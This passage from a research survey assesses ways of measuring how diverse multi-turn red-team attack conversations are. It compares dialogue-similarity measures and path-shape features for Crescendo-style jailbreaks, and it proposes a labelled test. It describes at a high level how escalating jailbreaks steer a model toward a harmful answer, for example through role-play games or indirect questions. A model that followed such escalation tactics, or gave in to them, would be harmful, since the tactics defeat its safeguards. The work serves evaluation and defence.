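*DialFork* provides the largest test of these methods. Burdisso and colleagues had two language-model agents act out service tasks such as booking an apartment viewing, with the system agent following a prescribed workflow. They then reran each of the 2,134 dialogues with the same random seed, but at one of four points they told the system agent to depart from the workflow by following a different one, picking steps wrongly, pursuing another goal, or adding a conflicting constraint. Earlier departures leave less of the original procedure intact, so the versions from the four points have a known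 order of distance from the original.

A good measure should recover that order. The table gives Kendall's τ, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for chance. A τ of 0.84 means a measure orders about 92% of pairs correctly. Three of the seven encoders appear here. SBERT and Qwen3-Embedding are general-purpose, and Dialog2Flow was trained on dialogues.

| Encoder | Averaged turns | Whole transcript | Time warping | FlowScore |
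|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.728 | 0.623 | 0.738 | 0.843 |
| Qwen3-Embedding | 0.648 | 0.519 | 0.722 | 0.812 |
| Dialog2Flow | 0.762 | 0.747 | 0.742 | 0.834 |

Embedding the whole transcript did worse than averaging for every encoder. Truncation is an unlikely cause, since the dialogues average fewer than 300 words and Qwen3-Embedding, the weakest encoder here, accepts very long texts. Burdisso and colleagues attribute the result to shared content: a dialogue and its altered version are mostly the same, so their overall embeddings stay close.

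Time warping beat plain averaging for only two of the seven encoders. The same was true when the system agent picked steps wrongly, the error type where order should matter most. So taking order into account gave hardly any advantage on this benchmark.

The winner, FlowScore, ignores order completely. It looks up each message's most similar counterpart anywhere in the other dialogue and averages those similarities in both directions. If $P$ is the average from one side and $R$ the average from the other, then

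$$d_{\text{Flow}} = 1 - \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the earlier example, every message of the reversed conversation has an exact counterpart, so its distance is 0, while the delayed conversation's distance is 0.14. FlowScore therefore has the same flaw as averaging, and Burdisso and colleagues acknowledge that their version doesn't capture turn order. They expect an encoder that reads each turn in context to fix this, but they know of no public one.

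A measure that ignores order can score best on a test of procedure because most departures add messages that the original dialogue doesn't contain, such as questions about a different service, and a search for counterparts detects these well. The group with wrongly chosen steps includes dialogues with inverted order, but mixes them with dialogues that skip or repeat steps. The test shows how far one dialogue departs from another, not whether two dialogues make the same moves in a different order.

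The altered versions also open almost word for word like the original. A control that only counted identical opening messages reached a τ of 0.682, and one that counted turns reached 0.126. FlowScore scored higher than both, so it doesn't rely only on the shared opening, but two separately written attacks wouldn't share this kind of text.

Thirty annotators rated part of the data, covering the three types of departure that break the workflow. They scored how well each dialogue followed its procedure and didn't know how Burdisso and colleagues had built it. The average rating rose from 14 out of 100 for the earliest departures to 58 for the latest and 94 for unaltered dialogues. Within a set of four versions, the ratings matched the intended order with a τ of 0.64. FlowScore matches the intended order better than the annotators do, which may mean that it responds to traces of the construction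 that people don't notice or don't care about.

### Human judgements of similar conversations

Lavi and colleagues compared convED with human judgments more directly. They showed crowd workers an anchor conversation and two candidates and asked which candidate was more similar to the anchor. They used 500 of these triplets, all ones on which convED and averaged embeddings disagreed. On the 229 triplets where at least four of the five workers agreed, convED matched the workers' choice 73.3% of the time and averaged embeddings matched it 26.7% of the time.

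The two figures add up to 100% because one method had to be right whenever the other was wrong. On random triplets, the methods agreed 68.4% of the time. If the workers' preferences were the same on all the triplets where the methods disagreed, then across the whole collection convED would match people about 15 percentage points more often than averaging would. That is still a respectable gain, but the workers disagreed with each other on more than half of the triplets, so people don't always share one idea of what makes conversations similar.

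The crowd workers judged general similarity, not the order of moves. To test order, Lavi and colleagues used datasets in which each message was already labeled with its function, such as requesting a location. They computed the edit distance between the label sequences and checked how closely each text-based measure followed it.

| Dataset | convED | Averaged embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted dialogues about events | 0.540 | 0.265 |
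| Forum questions about Microsoft products | 0.301 | 0.031 |

These are Pearson correlations. convED's is clearly the highest, but on the real forum conversations it accounts for only about 9% of the variation in label-based distance. The comparison also favors convED because the reference is itself an edit distance.

In red-team conversations, topic can also distort the scores, because alignment determines only which messages are compared, while the encoder determines how far apart they are. In Song and colleagues' controlled test, a prompt's intent mattered far more than its strategy. If aligned messages behave the same way, time warping would place the user who asks background questions about a different novel farther away than the one who proposes a game about the same novel. An order-aware score across intents therefore also needs turn vectors that don't mostly reflect topic.

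### Graphs of dialogue moves

One way to get such vectors is to train the encoder on labels for what each message does. In *Dialog2Flow*, Burdisso, Madikeri and Motlicek (2024) combined twenty datasets of task-oriented dialogues containing 3.4 million messages. They standardised the labels for each message's function and the kind of information it concerns, then trained an encoder to place messages with similar labels close together. Clustering the embeddings turns each dialogue into a sequence of cluster numbers, to which any measure for sequences can be applied.

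General encoders don't separate functions well. In *Dialog2Flow*'s evaluation, text-embedding-3-large gave messages with the same label an average cosine similarity of 0.541 and messages with different labels 0.424, a gap of 0.117. Song and colleagues used this encoder to reward CoFiBreak's scripts. The best version of Dialog2Flow had a gap of 0.597 on messages held out from its training datasets, but only 0.193 on transcripts of spoken conversations from outside those datasets. Its advantage could shrink again on attacks, because the booking dialogues it was trained on contain few moves like casting the assistant as a character.

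The sequences can also form a graph, with clusters of messages as nodes and transitions as edges. Ben Ammar and Bennani (2025), in *A Computational Approach to Modeling Conversational Systems*, embedded messages with a MiniLM encoder, clustered them, had a language model name each cluster, and estimated how often one cluster follows another. VISTA computes the same transition shares for tools. The count should exclude jumps from the end of one conversation to the start of the next. In a collection of five-message attacks, those jumps would make up nearly a fifth of all transitions.

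Comparing transitions works well on the worked example. The paths a-b-c and c-b-a have no transitions in common, so they count as completely different. The paths a-b-c and s-a-b-c share two of three transitions, so their distance is 1/3 if we define distance as the fraction of transitions they don't share. But a transition covers only two neighbouring moves, so it can't show whether an attacker returned at the end to something it set up at the beginning.

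Researchers usually simplify such graphs to make them readable, but this is a bad idea for measuring diversity because it can remove the rare transitions where an unusual escalation path would appear. Ben Ammar and Bennani removed rare transitions and cycles until the graph looked like a tree. In MultiWOZ and ABCD, two collections of service dialogues, the simplified graphs contained on average only 17.5% and 17.2% of a conversation's transitions, respectively.

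*DialFork* also has a graph-based measure, FlowKL, which builds a graph from reference dialogues, scores how probable each dialogue is under that graph, and compares the distributions of scores in two sets. It recovered the known order of departures with a τ of 0.882, which isn't significantly different from the results of two measures that compare sets of embeddings without a graph. FlowKL has two drawbacks as a diversity measure. Two sets of attacks can come out as similar if they are equally improbable for different reasons. Also, by its definition, a dialogue's score covers only transitions already in the reference graph, so a completely new move could go uncounted.

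### Describing the shape of a path

Researchers can describe how each conversation progresses instead of comparing conversations with each other. *TROJail* embeds the original harmful goal and each of the target's replies, then plots the cosine similarity between goal and reply at every turn. The similarity rose steadily in successful attacks but not in failed ones. A judge's harmfulness rating jumped only at the last turn of successful attacks, so it gives less information about how they progressed.

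The last point of a successful attack's curve is high partly because an attack counts as successful only if the target's final reply answers the goal. *TROJail* found that final replies were less similar to the goal in longer conversations than in shorter ones, and attributed this to the extra content in longer exchanges. Two curves can therefore differ in height only because the conversations differ in length.

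A diversity score could compare these curves with time warping. Each curve measures progress towards its own goal, so the comparison would ignore much of the topic. The user who asks about the novel set on a ship would have nearly the same curve as the one who asks about the country house. But the user who proposes a game might also have the same curve, because a curve shows how fast a conversation approaches its goal and not which moves the user makes to get there.

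Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, used a richer description. They treated each conversation as a path through the embedding space and computed statistics of its shape. With $v_1, \ldots, v_N$ for the embeddings of the messages, three of them are

$$\ell = \sum_{i=1}^{N-1} \lVert v_{i+1} - v_i \rVert, \qquad D = \lVert v_N - v_1 \rVert, \qquad \eta = \frac{D}{\ell}$$

Some features describe the length of the path, the distance between its ends, and its directness. Others describe, for instance, how long the path keeps moving in the same direction along one dimension of the space.

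The three statistics are the same for the original path and its reverse. For a-b-c, each step has length 1.41, so $\ell$ is 2.83, $D$ is 1.41 and $\eta$ is 0.5, and c-b-a gives the same values. Any three unrelated moves would too. Some of the other features do depend on direction, such as one that measures whether a path differs from its reverse.

Ozmen and Majumdar used the features to predict whether an attack would succeed. They ran 7,525 Crescendo attacks of at most eight turns against four targets and trained simple classifiers on each attack's features. The classifiers had an AUROC of 0.991.

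The classifiers had mostly learned the number of turns. Every failed attack ran to the limit of eight turns, while the successful ones ended after 3.3 turns on average. Removing the turn count from the features made no difference because path length, which grows with every message, took its place. Velocity and average step size also carried information about the number of turns. Using a simple statistical model, Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that the number of turns accounted for about 95% of the classifiers' ability to separate successes from failures.

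They then kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut each one to six. That left 2,926 conversations, 21.9% of them successful, and the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. A sparse encoder based on word counts did about as well as a modern dense one. With only the first two turns, the AUROC was 0.61.

Even this remainder may not be purely about shape. Unlike a failed attack, one that succeeded at exactly turn six contains the reply that fulfilled the goal, although this can't affect the two-turn result. Attack success rates also vary across the four targets, from 48% to 81%. Because the features include the shape of the target's replies, a classifier could predict success partly by identifying the target. Repeating the analysis separately for each target would check this.

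The experiment tests predictions of outcomes rather than escalation paths, and it uses a single attack method. For diversity scores, it mainly shows that conversation length matters. If two attackers stop at different points, any statistic that accumulates over turns will make their conversations look different, even if they used the same approach. Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without equal lengths, which diversity studies could easily do.

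### When the target shapes the path

A path can also vary because of the target. *SEMA-Auto* distinguishes attackers that write their whole script in advance from attackers that react to the replies. For an intent $x$, with attacker messages $q$, target replies $r$ and a judge's verdicts $v$ on the earlier turns, the distinction is

$$\text{scripted: } (q^1, \ldots, q^T) \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x), \qquad \text{reactive: } q^t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x,\ q^{<t},\ r^{<t},\ v^{<t})$$

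An attacker has a single diversity score for all targets only if it is scripted. A reactive attacker's later messages depend on everything the target has said, so its score can differ between targets. In the detective-novel example, the user can keep talking about the guests if the assistant chats freely about them, but the same user goes back to the author if the assistant refuses.

As a result, a well-defended target could make an attacker look more inventive. Refusals prompt new attempts, which lengthen the path and add moves even if the attacker has no new ideas. Embedding only the attacker's messages doesn't solve this, because the target's replies have already influenced them.

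The judge can also affect the path. Many reactive attackers stop when a judge inside the loop accepts a reply, and *SEMA-Auto* warns that language-model judges can give different verdicts on the same text even at temperature zero. Two otherwise identical conversations could therefore end at different turns by chance.

*SEMA-Auto* trains its attacker to decide when to stop. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, attackers with the same settings but different random seeds ended up either always stopping after one message or always continuing to the limit. One attacker of each kind would have very different path lengths without having learned different strategies.

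A red team can estimate how much of the variation between attempts comes from the target by running the attacker several times on the same intents against several targets. If attempts against different targets are farther apart than attempts against the same one, the targets are influencing the path. With seeded reruns like those in *DialFork*, a researcher could test this more cleanly by rerunning a conversation up to a chosen turn, replacing the target's reply with another model's, and measuring how far the attacker's next messages move. Variation between runs that receive identical replies comes from the attacker.

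### Checking a score against labelled paths

No red-teaming study seems to have compared a diversity score with human-labelled escalation paths. The closest test that controls for topic comes from research on online debates.

*A Similarity Measure for Comparing Conversational Dynamics* (Jung, Zhang and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2025) introduces ConDynS. A language model summarises how each conversation unfolds without mentioning its topic, then turns the summary into an ordered list of patterns, such as a sarcastic reply followed by an apology. The model scores each pattern from 0 to 1 for how well it matches the other conversation's transcript, with a lower score if it appears out of order. ConDynS averages the scores for each conversation's patterns, then takes the mean of the two averages.

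To test it, Jung and colleagues took 50 real debates with human-written summaries. From each summary, a language model wrote a new conversation with the same dynamics. It wrote a second conversation from the summary of a different debate, chosen so that only one of the two debates turned into a personal attack. A measure passes if it places the original debate nearer to the conversation with the same dynamics than to the second one. The table gives the percentage of passes. In the last column, the conversation with the same dynamics has a different topic from the original, and the second conversation has the same topic.

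| Measure | Same topic for all | Different topic for both | Misleading topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConDynS | 92 | 94 | 86 |
| Cosine between summaries | 66 | 74 | 66 |
| Cosine between transcripts | 52 | 50 | 2 |
| Language model rating transcripts | 58 | 68 | 44 |

The transcript embeddings selected the conversation on the same topic in 49 of 50 cases. When the topic was held fixed, they did no better than chance. This suggests that whole-transcript diversity scores may be unreliable even within one intent. Summaries of behaviour improved the results a lot, which supports using them as described for plans and summaries.

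The test provides only limited evidence that a measure registers order. A debate that turns hostile differs from one that doesn't in tone as well as sequence, so a measure could pass by detecting the insults, and none of the conditions changes the order of turns within a conversation. With 50 triplets, the true rate behind the 86% could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 93%. The new conversations were also simulated and, as Jung and colleagues note, contained less vulgar language than real ones.

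Jung and colleagues also used ConDynS to measure diversity. Debates in which someone changed their mind had an average similarity of 0.52 to one another, compared with 0.39 for debates on the same posts that failed to persuade. Successful persuasion seems to follow fewer routes, and Tava similarly found that successful attacks resemble each other. The method takes a lot of computation because a model has to reread the transcripts for each comparison, and grouping 200 conversations took 19,900 comparisons.

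A direct test for red teaming could borrow this design. The researchers would fix an intent, choose several distinct paths to it, and have people write or select conversations that follow each one. Other annotators, who don't know the intended path, would label the moves in every conversation and say which conversations take the same route. Each score would then face triplets like these:

| What the triplet tests | Should be nearer to the original | Should be farther away |
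|---|---|---|
| Wording | A paraphrase that keeps every move | Another path to the same intent |
| Order | The same path after a greeting | The same moves in another order |
| Topic | The same path to a different intent | Another path to the same intent |

Judging from the worked example, averaging and turn-aligned distance should fail on order. Alignment with ordinary encoders should do better on order but may fail on topic. The distance between paraphrases of the same path comes from wording alone, so it also gives a baseline for every other distance.

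Reordering needs care because a message such as "tell me more about that" makes no sense before the message it refers to. The writers could use moves that stand alone, then run the reordered script against the target again so that the replies fit. The annotators should also decide whether a reordering counts as a new path. Moving the harmful request to the start would certainly matter to a tester, but swapping two background questions may not.

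With about 200 triplets per row, a score performing at chance would fall between 43% and 57%, a range narrow enough to detect a score that works only slightly. The conversations needn't be harmful, because the same kinds of escalation can occur with an assistant told to keep a novel's ending secret. Volunteers could label those conversations without reading dangerous content.
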